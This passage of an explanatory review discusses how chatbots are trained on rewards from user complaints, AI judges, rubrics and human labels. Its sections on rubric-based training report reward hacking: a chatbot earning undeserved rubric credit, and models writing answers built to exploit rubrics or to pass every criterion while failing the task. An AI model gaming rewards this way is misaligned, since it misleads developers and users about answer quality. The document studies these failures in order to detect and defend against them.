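Most of the evidence against relying on users concerns their approval, but users also point out specific faults in their follow-up messages. If an AI judge can find these faults on its own, a developer can avoid the privacy problems of reading the messages. Otherwise, taking people out of the process loses information that the judge will not replace.

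### Learning from complaints

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether the content of users' complaints could improve a chatbot. They collected requests that had led to a complaint from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4o mini wrote two new answers to each request, one given only the request and the other given the old answer and the complaint as well. The researchers then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on 20,000 answers of one type or the other. GPT-4 scored the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions written for the test, and on WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users.

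| Source of requests, model trained | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and hurt in all four WildBench comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the requests less closely.

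A reward model also compared the two kinds of new answer directly. On the LMSYS requests, it preferred the answer informed by the user's complaint 19 per cent of the time when given only the original request, and 48 per cent of the time when also given the complaint.

### Errors planted in good answers

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied in September that complaints do help and that automated judges fail to detect this. They planted errors themselves so that they would know what was wrong with each answer. They had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty copies of each of o3's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. One copy swapped cause and effect, one left out an essential detail, one replaced a name or number with a similar one, and one reversed a logical condition. In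 one of the paper's examples, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database lost the words "WHERE status = 'inactive'", so it would have deleted every account. Annotators checked 64 of the copies and confirmed that 92 per cent were wrong.

For each copy, Gemini also wrote a short complaint in the style of a hurried user, explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised every faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the right correction and checked whether each revision had fixed the error. Separately, without seeing the complaint, it judged which of the two revisions was better.

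The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Some complaints only reflect a personal preference, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. The researchers therefore used a model to remove complaints that would not apply to other people asking the same question. Figures in the table are percentages.

| | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
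|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed without the complaint | 86.3 | 42.7 |
| Planted errors fixed with the complaint | 95.6 | 77.9 |
| Judge preferred the only revision that fixed the error | 54.6 | 80.8 |
| Real complaints resolved without seeing them | 70 | 26 |
| Real complaints resolved after seeing them | 89 | 53 |
| Judge preferred the only revision that resolved the complaint | 34 | 54 |

(For Qwen3-8B's planted errors, the paper's tables give 49.2 and 80.8 where its text gives 42.7 and 77.9. The gain exceeds 30 points either way.)

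A model can be expected to fix more errors when it is told the correction, and these invented users were always right, unlike real users. Even a bare "wrong" raised the share of errors fixed by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen. In 205 cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error only when it was given the user's complaint. The judge preferred the corrected revision in only 54.6 per cent of these cases and the one that was still wrong in 39.0 per cent.

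Yet on a simpler test, the same judge chose o3's original answer over the faulty copy about 98 per cent of the time, although the two differed in little except the error. That implies fewer than 50 mistakes, even if the test included another 1,000 faulty copies of creative writing. If all of those mistakes had involved the 205 difficult errors, they would account for only about half of the 93 cases in which the judge failed to choose the corrected revision.

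The other changes in the revisions probably affected the judge's choices. Without the complaint, Gemini 3 Flash focused more on tone and layout, and the judge seems to have favoured the more polished answers. To try to get answers that were both polished and correct, Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised the uncorrected answers a second time, again with or without the complaint. In the 123 cases where only the version with the complaint fixed the error, the judge chose that version 34.2 per cent of the time. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. The judge could detect most of the errors, but often overlooked them or gave them too little weight when the answers differed in other ways.

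### Judging what a model cannot fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that models are worst at judging the errors they cannot fix. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose between pairs of Qwen3-8B's revisions in which only the one informed by the complaint was right. Gemini chose correctly 87.7 per cent of the time when it had been able to fix the error unaided, but 72.2 per cent of the time when it had needed the complaint to fix it.

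This makes sense if recognising an error takes much the same knowledge as correcting it. But 72.2 per cent is still well above chance, and some errors may be hard for everyone to spot, so the result doesn't establish what causes the correlation. Whatever its cause, the correlation is a problem for training, because if the judge and the chatbot have similar abilities, the judge's scores will be least reliable on the errors that the chatbot most needs help with.

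A stronger judge helps only if it is much stronger than the model it judges. On Qwen3-8B's pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.8 per cent of the time and Qwen itself 67.6 per cent. On Gemini 3 Flash's pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 54.6 per cent of the time and Flash itself 54.4 per cent. A developer training the strongest model available has no stronger judge to use.

The figures from real conversations are much weaker evidence. They depend on a model's verdict on whether each revision resolved the complaint, and a person who reviewed 63 of these verdicts often disagreed. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect) was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. If the person and the model had each passed half the revisions, a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

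The figures of 34 and 54 per cent may therefore mix cases where the judge rejected a real improvement with cases where the automated check credited one that wasn't there. Nobody reviewed the judge's choices by hand, because the annotators found the answers too long and varied to compare reliably. The 54.6 per cent figure from the planted errors is more reliable.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train a model on their revisions, so they have not overturned the training results of Liu and colleagues. A judge that undervalues corrections might explain part of the loss on WildBench, but probably not all of Mistral's fall from 51.7 to 31.8.

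### Training against a rubric

All these judges compared finished answers, but during training the chatbot also changes in response to the judge's mistakes. In May 2026, researchers at Scale AI measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Either GPT-4o mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model, decided which of the rubric's criteria an answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also checked the answers but did not influence the training.

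Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the chatbot had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share showed no upward trend, staying at 15 to 21 per cent in medicine and 19 to 28 per cent in science. Starting with a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model did not prevent the rise under GPT-4o mini. On HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, the medical model trained with GPT-4o mini, the weaker judge, reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although GPT-4o mini's own scores kept rising.

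The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge gave full marks when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim. Under the pharmacist's warfarin rubric, for instance, an answer that only tells the reader to watch for bleeding might get credit for listing the signs of bleeding. GPT-OSS-120B made these mistakes about a seventh as often as GPT-4o mini, but the three types occurred in much the same proportions.

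The paper also proposes a way to decide, without a panel, when to stop training. The chatbot writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the chatbot learns the rubric's requirements. In the runs with the weaker judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

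Better judging did not solve every problem. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they saw the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training.

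The rubrics probably encouraged this, since 90.2 per cent of the points were for including something in the answer and 8.6 per cent were for avoiding errors or other faults. However, when judging without a rubric, the panel had instructions to count false claims and mark down long answers with several errors, which may have favoured the untrained model. No person compared the two models' answers.

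### A rubric that demands the wrong answer

A rubric can also give points for the error itself. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, wrote 169 tasks that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One asks for a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence includes no trials of whether it prevents infection, and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote this rubric for the task:

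| Criterion, in brief | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives one percentage with one decimal place | 15 |
| Uses no hedging or uncertain language | 15 |
| Gives 0.0% for preventing infection, as there are no trials | 20 |
| Gives 0.0% or about 50.0% for hospital patients | 20 |
| Justifies the number by the very low certainty of the evidence | 15 |
| Explains how the number follows from the evidence | 10 |
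| Uses only the supplied evidence | 5 |

An answer that gave the probability as 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no basis for an estimate scored 36. The rubric rewards treating a lack of evidence for a benefit as proof that there is none, so even a judge that applied it perfectly would reward that mistake.

Qin and colleagues had 11 models write rubrics for 150 of the tasks. For each rubric, Claude Opus 5 wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it alongside an honest answer, and Opus 5 checked it against a written list of what the evidence allowed. They counted a rubric as exploited if the answer violated the list but scored at least as well as the honest one. This happened for 8 per cent of the rubrics by Opus 5, the best writer, and 26 per cent of those by GPT-5.4-mini, the worst.

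These rates depend on which model does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers from the harder tasks, Opus 5 found that 33 per cent had been exploited, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67 per cent and GPT-5.6-sol 76 per cent. The other two models agreed with every violation Opus 5 found, so Opus 5 may have been too lenient. But all three used the same written lists, so their agreement does not prove them right. GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the 45 honest answers, and an audit found that some honest answers left out things the lists required.

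The rubrics worked better when nobody was trying to exploit them. On 18 of the harder tasks, a model that could not see the rubric wrote five answers to each. On 13 of these tasks, at least one answer was honest, and the answer the rubric scored highest was always an honest one. The other five tasks had no honest answers. Qin and colleagues did not train a chatbot. A chatbot in training falls somewhere between these two tests, since no one tells it to cheat but it keeps whatever habits raise its score.

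### What a stronger judge would fix

The warfarin question shows which of these failures a stronger judge would remove.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a stronger judge help? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misapplies a criterion | It gives credit for listing the signs of bleeding to an answer that names none | Yes, in most cases |
| The judge overlooks an error among other differences | It prefers a neatly laid-out answer with the wrong dose | Yes, if it is well ahead of the chatbot |
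| The rubric lacks a criterion | The answer invents a drug interaction that no criterion mentions | Only if the judge may also mark errors outside the rubric |
| The rubric rewards an error | A criterion gives points for saying that food makes ibuprofen safe | No, because it would apply the criterion more faithfully |
| The judge lacks a fact about the user | The father has had a stomach ulcer, which his daughter mentions only in her next message | No, unless the judge sees that message |

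Fixing the two rubric failures requires changing the criteria. Qin and colleagues added an instruction that rubrics should reward faithful handling of the evidence. On the 45 hardest tasks, the share of exploited rubrics fell from 36 to 22 per cent for Opus 5 and from 67 to 49 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, although only Sonnet's fall was clearly larger than chance might produce.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, instead search for the holes in a rubric before training begins. Their method, released in October, works as follows:

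1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion while failing the task.
2. A judge confirms that the answer gets full marks.
3. Another model, which sees neither the rubric nor the score, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric so that the flawed answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the sound criteria have survived.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without a change. In a simple example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the attacker's answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the city, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

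Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The repairs raised average accuracy across nine test sets from 70.1 to 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 for the best earlier method. Accuracy reached only 71.7 per cent when the attacker described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers. The researchers also trained three small Qwen models with the repaired rubrics and with rubrics from four other methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style, though an AI judge did the scoring.

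A rubric repaired in advance may still develop new weaknesses as the chatbot improves. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on coding models, Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that no fixed reward stays effective and that developers must keep improving the checker alongside the model. Yang and colleagues say their method can be combined with measures taken during training, such as Rubric Dropout, which omits a random selection of criteria at each step so that the chatbot never trains on the same rubric twice.

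RubricArmor can also miss errors. In the main experiments, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the flawed answers, confirmed the flaws and repaired the rubrics. If that model accepted the false claim that food makes ibuprofen safe with warfarin, it would not confirm the claim as a flaw, and further rounds would not correct the rubric. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes at the confirmation step can pass into the finished criteria.

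## Ways to divide the work between people, AI judges and users

A person might spot a falsehood that RubricArmor's model accepts. But people can check only a small share of what a chatbot writes, so a developer has to decide where their judgement is most useful.

### Sending some comparisons to people

One way to save human effort is to have an AI judge label most comparisons and people label the rest. In *Hybrid Preferences*, first released in 2024, Miranda, Wang and colleagues proposed HyPER, an early router that decides which comparisons go to people. It predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of human and AI labels, then picks the mixture with the best predicted performance. Ding, Gao and colleagues point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) that the HyPER experiments covered reward models and the selection of ready-made answers, but not the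 training of a chatbot.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of answers and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model scored the supposedly better answer barely higher than the other, or lower. Such labels are likely to be wrong because they don't fit the pattern of the rest. The program automatically reversed the labels in the most extreme cases and sent the next group to people. Each human label counted several times in the next round of training so that the many AI labels did not outweigh it.

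The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, chose the model's answers after preference training over its answers before. People supplied 6 per cent of the labels for Anthropic's conversations and 7 per cent for the summaries.

| Labels used | Anthropic conversations (%) | Reddit summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
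| AI, plus human labels on suspect pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The choice of pairs mattered. Xu and colleagues think their method beat fully human labelling because it left out noisy pairs. However, the human labels were the ones already in the datasets, and Wu's new participants had matched Anthropic's labels only 56 per cent of the time, so labels recovered with less human work may still be wrong.

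The method can also miss an error that GPT-4o makes consistently. The reward model learns the error, so the wrong labels fit the pattern and people are unlikely to check them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the labels that fit best, but the sample covers fewer than one pair in 1,000.

Ding and colleagues use other models to look for confident mistakes. A small model estimates the probability p that a particular person would prefer the first of two answers. Three stronger models make their own estimates, which average μ. The expected squared error of the small model's label is then

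μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

If the small model predicts 0.9 and the other models average 0.3, the score is 0.57. If they all predict 0.5, it is 0.25. Human labels therefore go first to confident predictions that differ from those of the other models. With human labels on 20 per cent of comparisons, this method achieved 75 to 86 per cent of the improvement from labelling all of them. Labelling the comparisons where the small model's predictions were least certain achieved only 40 to 49 per cent. The preferences were synthetic and assigned to invented people, so the gains with real labellers could be quite different.

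### When another human label is worth buying

An AI judge can be uncertain because it has too little information about what people think, or because it predicts that they disagree. Another human label helps reduce the first kind of uncertainty but cannot remove a real disagreement. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates the two kinds by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to a certain number of human labels.

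Suppose a prediction is worth five labels and the judge expects people to split evenly on two questions. Nobody has labelled one of them, while ten people have already split five to five on the other. The best estimate for both is 50 per cent, so they look equally uncertain. But the evidence amounts to 5 labels for one question and 15 for the other, and the expected reduction in squared error from one more label is

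0.25/(5 + 1)² ≈ 0.0069 for the unlabelled question

0.25/(15 + 1)² ≈ 0.0010 for the labelled one

The same label is worth about seven times as much on the unlabelled question.

Lail tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs could receive another label, choosing them by ignorance removed 83 per cent more error than choosing them by total uncertainty. But picking the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well as choosing by ignorance, because the judge was roughly equally unfamiliar with all the pairs. Choosing by ignorance is more elaborate, and it has not yet been shown to be worthwhile on questions that vary in familiarity, which are the ones a chatbot developer cares about.

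The judge's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. In another experiment, it had to predict dice rolls from descriptions of the dice. Its confidence was about 91 out of 100 when it had no information about a die and near zero when it was told only that the die was weighted, yet its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

Looking for disagreements between the judge and people has a related drawback, because many of the judge's apparent mistakes will be on questions that one more opinion cannot settle. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected five human labels for each turn of a conversation. All five people agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and an AI judge's performance closely followed the level of human agreement.

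A developer also has to decide which AI verdicts to accept without a human check. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, found that judges overestimated how often people would agree with them. Their system starts with a cheap judge, passes doubtful comparisons to stronger ones and leaves the hardest undecided. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, ask one judge about each pair in both orders and accept the verdict only if the averaged probability is far enough from 50 per cent. They set the cut-off using a sample with human labels. For an error limit of 10 per cent, the number of errors among N accepted verdicts in the sample must not exceed

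0.10N − 1

so 500 accepted verdicts may include at most 49 errors. In tests, the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed just below the limit, and the method accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler ones.

People could then label the comparisons that the judge left undecided. But an "error" here means a disagreement with the human label, so the limit guarantees only agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. The guarantee also assumes that new comparisons resemble the sample, which becomes less likely as training changes the chatbot's answers.

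Users can help choose which answers people check. If a user complains that a date is wrong, the developer can send the answer to a claim check or a specialist to decide whether the complaint is justified. If the user was rejecting an unwelcome truth, the developer spends some time checking it, but the chatbot doesn't learn to avoid that truth. Complaints won't reveal errors that users fail to notice.

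Some labellers also deserve more weight than others. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each labeller's reliability during training, using only the labels and a record of who gave them. The method treats each label as either following the model's prediction or being a random guess, and gives less weight to people who seem to guess. On three sets of real labels, it beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. However, the researchers had deliberately combined the most and least reliable labellers, and the task was to sort short texts into fixed categories. The assumption of random guessing also fits poorly when labellers all fall for the same persuasive error.

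### Letting verified labels guide the rest

A human label can do more than correct one comparison, because an AI judge can use it as an example when labelling similar ones. The Chinese company Skywork AI did this on a large scale for a family of reward models released in July 2025. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. They began with eight rounds of the following steps:

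1. People verify a small set of labels. They must use a search engine to check facts and may consult AI models, but they make the final decision.
2. A reward model trained on AI-labelled pairs tries to predict the verified labels.
3. The program retrieves unverified pairs similar to the verified ones. It takes up to eight for each pair the reward model got wrong, and fewer where the model was confidently right.
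4. Several AI judges label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples.

These rounds covered about a million pairs. Reward models and AI judges then filtered the remaining tens of millions without further human work.

The researchers also relabelled their verified pairs in four ways and measured how well the new labels agreed with the verified ones. They call the search for similar examples "adaptive retrieval".

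| Who labelled the pairs | Objective questions (%) | Subjective questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75 | 63 |
| People without AI tools | 81 | 76 |
| AI with human curation | 87 | 77 |
| AI with human curation and adaptive retrieval | 93 | 84 |

The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because people produced the verified labels with AI tools available. But *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on how AI agents handle private information, also supports the use of examples. It found that AI judges came closer to the researchers' careful labels when shown people's annotations for the same prompt.

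The human-guided data also gave better results on outside benchmarks. After eight rounds, a reward model trained on it averaged 79.0, compared with 74.2 for one trained on data that only AI had filtered. When the researchers also reversed labels that the process had judged wrong, the scores were 83.0 and 74.5.

Labellers needed good tools to make this difference. In a separate test, labellers who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer required, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search and AI tools.

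Fewer than 20 people labelled a total of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That implies roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, or less than half a per cent of the number kept. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

The 26 million pairs covered languages and tasks unevenly. More than 95 per cent of the collected pairs were in English, and information-seeking and coding made up 73 per cent. The labellers gave priority to objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on, so they left out many close cases.

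Human guidance may also add less now that AI judges have improved. A panel of the project's own AI judges, which eventually included models that could search the web, averaged 86.0 on the benchmarks, about the same as the best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues lacked the resources to run the newest reasoning models over the whole collection.

### Correcting an automated average

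A small number of human checks can also reveal how far an automated score is off. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this, prediction-powered inference, in 2023. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. Applied to a chatbot's answers, the formula is

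estimate = mean automated score on many answers + mean (human score − automated score) on the audited few

Suppose a claim check passes 86 per cent of 10,000 answers, and specialists audit 400 of them chosen at random. They reject 35 answers that the claim check passed and accept 7 that it failed. The mean difference is (7 − 35)/400, or −7 percentage points, so an estimated 86 − 7 = 79 per cent of the answers are correct.

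The differences have a variance of about 0.10. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, is therefore

√(0.10/400 + 0.12/10,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. (The 0.12 is the variance of the automated scores.) With the 400 human verdicts alone, it would be

√(0.79 × 0.21/400) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 points. The specialists would have to audit about 630 answers to reach the same precision without the claim check.

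A poor AI judge can make the estimate worse. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68 per cent of about 55,000 comparisons of chatbots. If its mistakes favoured neither side, the differences between its choices and people's would have a variance of about 0.32. The variance of the human choices can't exceed 0.25, so the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. The paper deals with this by predicting which comparisons the judge will get right. A refinement called PPI++ instead adjusts how much the automated scores count.

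The correction applies only to the average, not to individual answers. In the example, the claim check has probably passed about 875 wrong answers among the 10,000, but the audit identifies only 35. Subtracting 7 points from every answer's reward would not help, because wrong answers would still score as well as right ones. A correction for the average over all subjects may also be badly wrong for a particular subject. If only 20 of the audited answers concerned drug doses, the standard error for that subject would be about 7 points.

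The audits must also be accurate. If the specialists overlooked 20 of the 35 errors that the claim check had missed, the estimate would be 84 per cent instead of 79, and the calculation would not show the mistake. The basic method also needs a random sample. Answers that a router has flagged as suspicious, or that users have complained about, will contain more errors than usual and make the chatbot look worse than it is. Newer versions can allow for selective sampling, but a developer using the basic method should keep the random audit separate from the search for errors.

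### Rewards that other signals can buy off

Training needs one reward for each answer, so a developer who has a claim check, an AI judge's rating and a prediction of users' reactions must combine them. A weighted sum, the obvious method, lets a high score on one make up for a low score on another. In Meta's experiment, giving more weight to heart reactions increased them, but it also lowered helpfulness and led to more safety violations.

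Two invented answers to the warfarin question contain 20 claims each. Answer A is accurate but dry. Answer B is warmer but includes the false claim that taking ibuprofen with food makes the combination safe. The weighted sum gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 and predicted approval a weight of 0.3. Under the minimum standard, any dangerous false claim reduces the reward to zero, and answers that pass receive their predicted approval score.

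| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Predicted user approval | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum | 0.880 | 0.905 |
| Reward with a minimum standard | 0.60 | 0 |

The weighted sum favours B because one dangerous error lowers its accuracy score by only a twentieth. A would come out ahead if the weight on accuracy were above 0.8, but that threshold would rise to 0.89 if B's approval rose to 1. Under the minimum standard, higher approval cannot make up for the error.

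Ding and colleagues prove a related result about dividing human labels between people. Suppose AI labels score 0.6 for how well they represent one person's preferences and 0.3 for another's, and a single human label would raise either score to 1. Using it for the second person gives the higher average, even if the developer had promised the first a score of 1. Giving the first person's score enough weight in the average would keep the promise, but the right weights depend on the case, whereas a developer can state a minimum score in advance.

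A minimum standard still depends on how reliably the checker catches errors. If it catches B's error with probability d, B's expected reward is 0.8(1 − d), which falls below A's 0.6 once d exceeds 25 per cent. EAVer, the best of the verifiers compared earlier, rejected about 64 per cent of unsupported claims. That would be enough if its misses were random, but a checker that always accepts the claim about food would give B the full 0.8 every time.

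A second minimum, such as including a warning about bleeding, would stop the chatbot from passing with an almost empty answer. If every answer to a prompt fails, they all receive the same reward and the chatbot learns nothing from them. A developer might therefore rank the failures by severity while keeping them all below any answer that passes. Strict minimums make most sense for errors that could seriously harm someone, while less serious errors, such as a wrong release date in a list of films, can remain part of the weighted sum.
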